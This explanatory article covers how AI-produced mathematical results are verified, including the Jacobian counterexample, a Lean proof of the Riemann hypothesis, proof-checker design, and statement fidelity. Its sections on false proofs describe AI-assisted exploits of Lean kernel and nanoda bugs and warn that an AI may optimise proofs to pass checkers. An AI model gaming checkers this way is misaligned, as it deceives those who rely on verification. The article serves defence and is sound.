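# How new knowledge produced by AI is verified, and whether discovery is limited by search or by insight

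## What has to be checked when an AI system claims a discovery

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, counterexamples and scientific hypotheses, and in 2025 and 2026 they settled several problems that had been open for decades. Verifying such a result means establishing that it is correct without relying on the system that produced it. A student can confirm some results by hand in an afternoon, while others run to millions of lines that nobody will ever read. Claims about nature need experiments as well as reasoning. Most of the well-documented cases come from mathematics, where checking is most exact.

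One of the best-known results is also among the easiest to check. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, is false. Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released the month before, and thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for raising the question. The post gave three polynomials but no argument. The polynomials came to 216 characters in all, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

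### The conjecture

A polynomial is an expression, such as x²y + 3z, that combines variables and numbers using only addition and multiplication. Three polynomials in x, y and z define a map of three-dimensional space, because their values at a point (x, y, z) are the coordinates of another point. Some maps have an inverse, a second map that returns every point to where it started. As the mathematician Melissa Lee explains in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, if a map sends two different points to the same place, it is impossible to tell from the output which one went in, so the map has no inverse.

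Calculus offers a test for whether the map has an inverse near a given point. The rates of change of each output with respect to each input at that point form a square array of nine numbers, called the Jacobian matrix. Its determinant is a number that gives the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume near the point. If the determinant is not zero, the map does not fold or crush the space around the point, and it has an inverse there.

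The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a map has an inverse near each point, and according to the conjecture it has an inverse on the whole space, which also consists of polynomials. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. With a single variable the claim is obvious, since a polynomial of constant non-zero slope is a straight line. With more variables, everyone who tried to prove it failed, including the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, whose claimed proofs contained subtle errors. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recalls that Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2, and that Moh confirmed the two-variable case up to degree 100. Gao also recalls,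 as a warning sign, that Pinchuk had built a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place even though its determinant, while not constant, is never zero.

### Two computations

Terence Tao, a mathematician who discussed the result two days later on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), prints the map in full. Its three components are

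F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must have a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and no inverse. The determinant is easiest to check first on the plane x = 0, where most terms vanish and the rows of the Jacobian matrix are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Expanding along the last row gives 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2 for all y and z. For general x, the terms can be collected by powers of z. Each component contains z only to the first power, so the determinant contains no power higher than z². The coefficient of z² is −9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ + 9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ = 0. The coefficient of z is also zero, which leaves −2. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* calls the whole calculation "a tedious but simple calculus exercise".

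The other computation is plain arithmetic with fractions. Put three particular points into the map:

| Point (x, y, z) | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The map sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no overall inverse, polynomial or otherwise, even though it has an inverse near every point, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

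In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, reaches the same verdict without the three points. His argument needs only the determinant and the third component, F₃, which factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting that inverse into F₃ would give a single variable. But the substitution would turn the two factors into non-constant polynomials, and a single variable is never the product of two such polynomials.

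### Finding and checking

The three polynomials and the three points together form a certificate, an object that lets others confirm a claim without repeating the search. The prime factors of a very large number are a more familiar example, since finding them may take years of computing but multiplying them together takes a moment. Checking a certificate requires no information about where it came from, so it didn't matter that, as Lee noted in the week of the announcement, nobody outside had learned how Alpöge prompted the model or what its output looked like. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that someone had already confirmed the result in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write statements and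 proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step.

Tao thinks that trying candidates by brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map. He points out that a determinant formed from polynomials of degree seven could have degree 18, so well over a thousand coefficients have to vanish at once, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

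The gap between the two tasks comes largely from the form of the question. The conjecture was a claim about every polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant, so a single counterexample disproves it. A proof would have had to cover infinitely many maps at once, and generally no short object can replace such an argument. Segre and Gröbner made errors in arguments of this sort, and other mathematicians had to read them closely to find the mistakes.

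### When the support is a long argument

A mathematical proof is a series of steps that ends at the claim. Each step must follow logically from earlier steps or established results, and one invalid step can ruin the proof. Traditionally, other mathematicians look for errors by reading the proof, and checking one of several hundred pages can take months of explanation to experts.

The counterexample came from Claude, which adds a difficulty. Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge amount of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Further training makes its answers far more reliable, but nothing in the process guarantees that a given sentence is true. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture. Claude replied that the question rested on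 a mistake, because the problem was open and nobody had found a counterexample, even though the same family of models had produced one. Claude's word is therefore weak evidence for or against the counterexample, but the arithmetic in the table does not depend on it.

A long proof has no such table to check it against. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding filler, and he doubted that they could yet manage a delicate proof of 150 pages. They went far beyond that four months later, when Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, concerns the infinitely many zeros of a certain function. Checking zeros one by one could refute it but never establish it, so the proof had to be an argument. Hindustan Times'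 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in print this argument would be far too long for any human to check.

Alpöge therefore released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The steps were checked by Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that determines whether a proof is accepted, and by several independently written checkers. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and proved theorems, certified "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A formal proof is a certificate too, since others can check it without repeating the search. But checking this one requires software, whereas a person can confirm the Jacobian map unaided. If Alpöge had offered the same argument only in prose,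 readers would have had little to judge it by except the reputation of its source.

No finite computation can settle an empirical claim. Suppose an AI system proposes that a certain compound slows the growth of a tumour. A computer can confirm that the prediction follows from a model of the cell, but the model may be wrong. People have to test the claim with experiments, whose results vary from one run to the next. Each experiment makes the claim more or less probable but doesn't prove it. Researchers stop testing when they judge the evidence strong enough for the use they have in mind.

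### Three questions inside the word "verified"

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis covered the statement as well as the proof. Both need checking because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem even when that theorem differs from the one mathematicians care about. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, August 2026) divides verification into three layers for this reason. Validity means that every step of an argument follows from its premises. Fidelity means that the statement proved matches the question asked. Significance covers whether the result is new and whether it matters.

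Kallel and El Louadi argue that machines can check only validity. A machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question only after someone has written the question in formal language, and checking that this translation is faithful is the same problem again. A person eventually has to judge whether the formal statement means what the field meant. Kallel and El Louadi add that referees used to make this judgement while reading the proof, because nobody can follow a proof line by line without understanding the objects in it. When a machine checks the proof instead, the judgement is lost unless someone makes it deliberately.

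The Jacobian case is simple enough to show all three layers. The counterexample's validity depends on the two computations above. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz repeated them within two days in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Checking that the formal statement matched the conjecture took more thought, even in this case. Ramos and colleagues wrote their own formal definition of a partial derivative, then proved that it agrees with the ordinary derivative of calculus, so readers need not take the definition on trust. Some versions of the conjecture require a determinant of exactly 1 instead of any non-zero constant. Ramos and colleagues met this requirement by multiplying the map's first component by −1/2, which makes the determinant 1 and still sends the three points to the same point. The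 number of variables is a more serious matter, because several specialists had long used the name "Jacobian conjecture" for the two-variable problem alone. In that sense, the announcement that "the jacobian conjecture is false" was broader than the map justifies. Ramos and colleagues expressly make no claim about two dimensions.

Mathematicians disagreed about the result's significance. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought the conjecture was probably the biggest in which AI had so far played a significant role, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was unimpressed because machines are good at going through large numbers of polynomials, and a bare counterexample teaches almost nothing about why the conjecture fails. Mathew, who had suggested the problem, also felt the lack of an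 explanation behind the formula. The outcome was not a complete surprise, since van den Essen and others had suggested years earlier that the conjecture might hold for two variables and fail for more.

Blumberg's complaint about the post was fair, but it soon became much weaker. Tao explains on What's new that the map comes from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be produced this way three times, once with each factor as the linear polynomial. Up to a change of coordinates, the counterexample is this multiplication restricted to a suitable three-dimensional slice, which is why it sends three points to the same point. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why that slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Credit for the ideas took longer to sort out.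 Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu had written a draft on closely related constructions, one version of which dates from January 2025. Alpöge later said that the three deserve recognition to the extent that their work had come close to the result.

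## How a proof checker works and how it can fail

Confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on how Lean decides that a proof is valid, and on how often proof checkers make mistakes. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft began developing Lean in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs work as intended. Mathematicians took it up later.

### Statements as types and proofs as terms

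Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers, dates and pieces of text, and many don't allow an operation on data of the wrong type. Lean uses the same idea for mathematics. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type, called a term. Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence. The type 2 + 2 = 4 has a term because the statement is true, while the type 2 + 2 = 5 has none. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement of the theorem.

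A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Here is a complete Lean proof that "Q and P" follows from "P and Q":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line introduces two arbitrary statements, P and Q, and an assumed proof h of "P and Q" (the symbol ∧ means "and"). After the last colon comes the statement to prove, Q ∧ P. The second line is the term that should prove it. It takes the pair h apart and puts the halves together in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of this term from the inside outwards:

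1. By assumption, h has the type P ∧ Q.
2. The second half of the pair, h.right, has the type Q, and the first half, h.left, has the type P.
3. And.intro combines a proof of any statement A and a proof of any statement B into a proof of A ∧ B. Here A is Q and B is P, so the whole term has the type Q ∧ P.
4. The theorem also states Q ∧ P. The two types match, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the proof had used "And.intro h.left h.right" instead, the term would have had the type P ∧ Q, and the kernel would have rejected it. P ∧ Q and Q ∧ P are logically equivalent, but the kernel compares their form, not their meaning. The kernel checks a proof of millions of lines the same way, one definition or theorem at a time, and later theorems can use those it has already accepted.

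A real kernel does more than this example suggests, because comparing two types may require computation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel unfolds the definition of addition and calculates until both sides are the same number. It also has to handle new types that users define. For example, a user can define the natural numbers by declaring that zero is a number and that every number has a successor, and the kernel then generates the principle of induction from this definition. A badly formed definition could generate a false principle, so the kernel has to check every definition first. Several of the bugs discovered in 2026 were in the code that handles these definitions.

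One type, called False, has no terms by design. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone with a term of type False could prove any theorem. A flaw that lets the kernel accept such a term is called a soundness bug.

### Axioms, gaps and the de Bruijn principle

Lean accepts a few principles, called axioms, without proof, and Mathlib normally uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second concerns quotients, in which mathematicians treat different objects as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any non-empty collection without specifying which one. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians take for granted.

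Authors can add axioms. A file that declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom could "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which authors write in place of a step they have not yet proved. Lean accepts "sorry" as a proof of anything, but prints a warning and records an extra axiom.

A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, whether directly or through other results in the library. The course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teach students to use it to distinguish a finished proof from one that depends on an unproved assumption. A script on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, automates this check. One file states the theorem with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof, and a second file must supply the proof. The script has the kernel recheck everything in both files,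 then confirms that the second file's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

People rarely write terms by hand. They call tactics, which are programs that search for a suitable term, or have an AI system write the whole file. Tactics contain far more code than the kernel and have bugs, and AI models also make mistakes. But the kernel checks every term, whatever its source, so a faulty tactic normally results in a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. The de Bruijn principle, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician and pioneer of computer-checked proof, is that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, simple program can check, so that users need to trust only that program. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes this design as a natural fit for mathematical reasoning by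 AI.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's files contained 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (Lean's term for source files). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The joint statement applies four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Two concern the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from Mathlib, not Alpöge. The other two require that the library compiles and that the proof is valid.

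When Lean compiles a module, it runs the tactics, builds the terms and passes them to the kernel. Dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors and all obtained the same proof file, so a damaged download or a faulty computer is unlikely to explain the result.

Compiling a proof is not enough when its origin is in doubt. A Lean module can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious one could tamper with the record of what the kernel has accepted. Checkers guard against this by replay, in which the kernel checks the finished definitions and theorems again. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed both compilation and replay, citing the public log of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. According to the log, the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those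 theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

The communities also exported the proof to a file that contains only definitions, statements and terms. Nothing in such a file can run, so any malicious code in the original modules could not interfere with the checks on it. An export also lets other people's software check the proof. Chris Bailey wrote one such checker, nanoda, in the programming language Rust. Another is lean4lean, which *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs of their own correctness.

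HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives some of the running times from Sutherland's log. For comparison, the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean, measures how long each one takes to check Mathlib.

| Checker | Language | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib alone, in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | accepted all modules | 33.7 minutes |
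| nanoda | Rust | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | accepted all modules | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | accepted | 9.6 minutes |

The last two columns are not directly comparable. The Arena converts the number of instructions into time at a fixed rate and ignores any gain from running several processors at once, which probably explains how con-leche finished the longer proof so quickly. Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but they passed after Sutherland raised it.

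Some checks had not finished when the communities announced their verdict. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November Sutherland's log still showed the official kernel's check of the full export and a final end-to-end check in progress. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so presumably another volunteer had completed that run. In any case, the kernel had already replayed the proof module by module, and other checkers had accepted the full export.

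Human readers could not have replaced these programs. At one minute per line, the proof would take about 290,000 hours to read, or some 145 years of full-time work. Accuracy is an even greater obstacle. Suppose that a team of readers is so careful that only one error per million lines escapes them, and that the errors fall independently of one another. The chance that none remains in the whole proof is then

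(1 − 1/1,000,000)^17,374,215 ≈ e^(−17.4) ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 3 in 100 million. On average about 17 errors would remain. For a 99% chance of a proof without errors, the readers would have to miss no more than one error in 1.7 billion lines. An error does not always make a theorem false, since mathematicians can often repair the argument, but nobody could rely on a proof of this length until they had found and repaired every one.

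### False proofs that passed

Proof checkers have accepted false theorems. The most striking case, in July 2026, involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that established nothing about the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

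Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced the failure to two unrelated bugs, in an account that skybrian quotes in the Tildes forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel failed to check some of the parameters in one unusual kind of type definition. The older version of nanoda did check them, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The false proof contained an expression that the official kernel did not inspect and that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

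On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura stresses that the rules of Lean's logic were sound and that the program had failed to apply them. Lean's normal input checks catch the faulty definition, so an ordinary user would not have run into the bug. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug.

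It is less clear how one proof came to exploit both bugs. About a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda and Bailey's project had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced around the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

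Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's explanation. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from Lean's non-profit developer, describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz "disproof" appeared. That bug mattered less because exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. After the Collatz episode the developers examined the kernel more thoroughly, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the repairs made over the following two weeks. Some of the bugs could not be exploited through a proof exported to a separate file. The Collatz bug and one other could, so they also affected users of comparator, the tool that Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs of doubtful origin.

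More repairs followed on 21 August. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a flaw in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. Because of this flaw, whether the kernel accepted two expressions as equal could depend on which comparisons it had made before. An OpenAI agent then used the flaw to construct two different false proofs. Some of the other faults were in lower-level code that the kernel relies on. On a computer with enough memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, and old versions of a widely used arithmetic library sometimes calculated wrongly.

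A false proof can also get through even if the kernel has no fault. In September the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in a basic Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that the bug let a nonsensical few-line "proof" of the theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove, receive the blue marks Lean uses to signal success. A user who relies on these marks is trusting the whole program, which is much larger than the kernel.

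Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. People working with Claude found seven in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He did not gloat, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, but he criticized the size of the kernel. As readers of the post discussed on Hacker News, Lean and Rocq keep each proof as a term and evaluate recursive functions inside the kernel, so the kernel must also contain the rules for complicated definitions. The proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of about 500 lines because it does almost no evaluation there and builds such definitions outside the kernel from simpler logical steps.

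The bugs of 2026 lend some support to Paulson's view, since several concerned definitions that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. But Lean has the advantage of keeping each proof as a term. This mattered in November because it lets anyone export the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and check it with different software.

None of these bugs is known to have overturned an established result. People or AI systems looking for weaknesses found nearly all of them, and in the Arena a repaired official kernel still accepts all of Mathlib. But the bugs show that "Lean accepted it" is weaker evidence when whoever wrote the proof has a reason to exploit the checker, or when an AI system will use any route to acceptance.

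### How much a second checker adds

The usual safeguard against kernel bugs is to check each proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times says that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in a thousand of the invalid proofs that people submit by accident. If their failures are independent, only one in a million will get past both.

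However, the checkers may not be fully independent. Carneiro based lean4lean's treatment of type definitions on the official kernel, and de Moura reports that lean4lean therefore had the same bug that the Collatz "disproof" exploited. Programmers can also make the same mistake when they write their code separately. One flaw that Lean FRO fixed in August allowed a false proof that nanoda also accepted, although the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

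The Arena gives a rough measure of how often this happens. In February 2026 it had five checkers, three of them complete, according to Breitner (2026), who helps to run it. By late November it had 36 entries, including several variants of the same program, in languages as varied as Haskell, COBOL and TeX. The Arena runs them on 97 invalid proofs and about 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda reject all the invalid proofs, but nine entries accept at least one. Six entries, apparently from four separate projects, accept the same invalid proof. If their errors were independent, four projects would be unlikely to fail the same test. But some overlap is expected, because the tests concentrate on points where programmers are known to go wrong.

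The argument becomes weaker still when someone optimises a proof to pass. An AI system may generate thousands of attempts and keep whichever the checkers accept. The proportion of random errors that slip past both checkers then matters much less than whether a false proof exists that passes both, and whether the system can find it. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns of this in its note on the Collatz bug. Because the official kernel did not inspect part of the proof, an author could use that part to exploit an unrelated bug in another checker, as Kumar's "disproof" did.

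A second checker still makes the search harder. The Collatz "disproof" needed two distinct bugs, and a version of nanoda only a week newer would have rejected it. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date. The August discoveries support this, since nanoda rejected both false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built.

It also helps to withhold some checkers from the system that searches for the proof. A system that can submit its attempts to every checker can exploit all their weaknesses at once. If it can use only one, a false proof will pass the others only by luck or because they share a flaw. Publication gives similar protection. Alpöge's files have been public since 20 November, so they cannot be adapted to a checker written later. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass the official kernel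 and several other programs, all after the summer's repairs. Two of those programs had also been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

### Checkers with a proof of correctness

A proof that a checker is correct covers all inputs, including those that no tester thought of trying and those that an adversary or an AI system has designed to make it fail. To make such a proof possible for Lean, Carneiro wrote a checker called lean4lean in Lean itself. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so he could use it to state and prove theorems about the checker. By 2024 lean4lean could check all of Mathlib, 20% to 50% more slowly than the official kernel, and Carneiro had proved parts of lean4lean correct.

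The joint statement of November 2026 goes further for con-leche and con-ron. Each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This also answers the worry that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. Comparing checkers would not reveal one if they all followed the same faulty rules. Such guarantees may limit which proofs a checker can judge. In the Arena, neither program gives a wrong answer, but each declines to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem is much safer with a checker that sometimes declines than with one that sometimes accepts a false proof.

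A proof that a checker is correct "relative to set theory" rests on an assumption that no software can remove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so such a proof has to assume something from outside the system. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a certain extension of standard set theory is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied these sets for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the extension is consistent.

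Somebody also has to check the correctness proof. If Lean checks it, the argument is circular, because a bug in Lean could in principle let a faulty correctness proof through. But one correctness proof covers every theorem the checker will ever examine, so it is worth people's time to study it closely and check it with many different programs. They also have to make sure it describes the rules of Lean's logic accurately.

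Even a correct checker can fail if the compiler that translates its source code into machine instructions, the operating system, the memory or the processor does not work as intended. The overflowing counter and the faulty arithmetic library of August 2026 were problems at this level, and could have caused a kernel to give wrong results even if its own logic was perfect. Lean FRO notes that kernels that did not use the affected components would have caught the errors. There is therefore good reason to use several checkers, even verified ones, written in different languages and run on different machines.

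## Whether the proved statement is the one that was asked

Even a perfect proof checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A single mistake in the statement can turn a deep problem into a trivial one, or a false claim into a true one.

### Two quantifiers in the wrong order

Suppose someone asks whether the whole numbers have an upper limit, a single number c that no whole number exceeds. They don't, because c + 1 exceeds c. The claim contains two quantifiers, the logical phrases "there is" and "for every". It is that there is a c such that, for every n, n ≤ c. Swap the two phrases and the claim becomes that for every n there is a c such that n ≤ c. Now c may change with n, so choosing c = n is enough. In Lean, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the proof takes one line:

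```
theorem upper_limit : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ c : Nat, n ≤ c :=
  fun n => ⟨n, Nat.le_refl n⟩
```

The kernel correctly accepts this theorem because it is true; only its name is misleading. The mistake is easy to spot in a statement this short, but in research mathematics a similar mistake may be in a definition several files away.

A swap of this kind occurred in Flyspeck, one of the most careful formalizations ever attempted. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, led the project, which completed a formal proof in 2014. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales shows that inside a ball of radius r, the spheres fill at most π/√18 + c/r of the volume. The intended claim has one constant c for all arrangements. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Scharf pointed out in 2017 that c may depend on the arrangement in the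 version Hales proved.

The swap matters much less here than with the whole numbers. For any one arrangement c is fixed, so c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, and the density over all of space is at most π/√18, which is the traditional conjecture. The weaker version does lose uniformity. A single c guarantees a radius beyond which every arrangement fills less than 75% of the ball, while a separate c for each arrangement allows that radius to vary without limit. Somebody still had to notice the order of the quantifiers and work out on paper that the famous theorem still follows.

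### Erdős's questions and what he meant by them

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Part of Aletheia checks solutions in ordinary language, and it passed 212 of them. Mathematicians then graded these, first in a quick pass that left 27 serious candidates and then with specialists. They could not give a clear verdict on 12, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report the results for the other 200:

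| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, about four in five did not answer the intended question. Most of these used the wrong convention, because Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site, and terms such as "convolution" and "complete" have more than one standard meaning. In other cases, the problem statement on the site, or Erdős's own, lacked a condition, which made the problem too easy.

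Problem 75 is an example of a slip by Erdős himself. It concerns graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and edges that join some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The stronger form of the problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which any n vertices include some fixed fraction of n with no edges between them. One of DeepMind's models found such a graph, although people had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom of set theory. The graph's vertices are pairs (x, y), with x before y in a very large ordered set, and an edge joins each (x, y) to each (y, z). If a coin toss colours each element of the ordered set red or blue, no edge joins two pairs that both have a red first element and a blue second element,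 because the shared element y would have to be both colours. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being coloured this way, so for any n vertices, some colouring gives at least a quarter of them this pattern.

The argument is sound, but this graph has far more than ℵ₁ vertices, and the intended problem allows only ℵ₁. Erdős had included that condition in two papers but omitted it in another, from 1995, which the website copied accurately. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside specialists. Their longest task was finding out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature, which took more time than checking proofs. Nine of the final 13 answers were already in the literature.

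Models have improved greatly since December 2025, so a repeat of the screening would probably produce far fewer flawed proofs. It is less clear whether there would be fewer valid proofs that miss the intended question. A question with a missing condition usually has an easy reading, and a system that looks for any valid proof will tend to prove that reading first.

A month after the Aletheia run, a forum had to settle the wording of another Erdős problem before an AI proof could count as a solution. Problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. This is trivial if a and b can be anything. When a = n, both products equal n! b!, so the first always divides the second, and a + b − n equals b, which can be as large as you like. Erdős can hardly have meant that, but the website's wording left his meaning unclear.

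*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. Participants in the site's forum discussed what Erdős must have wanted and agreed that this was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the reading they had settled on, and by 6 January Aristotle had proved that too. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, the final theorem gives infinitely many triples in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = n, while a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI on its own. Lean had accepted both proofs, and the forum participants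 recognized the first as partial only by discussing what Erdős meant.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalized them. The fourth result disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A critic rejected this result the day after the release.

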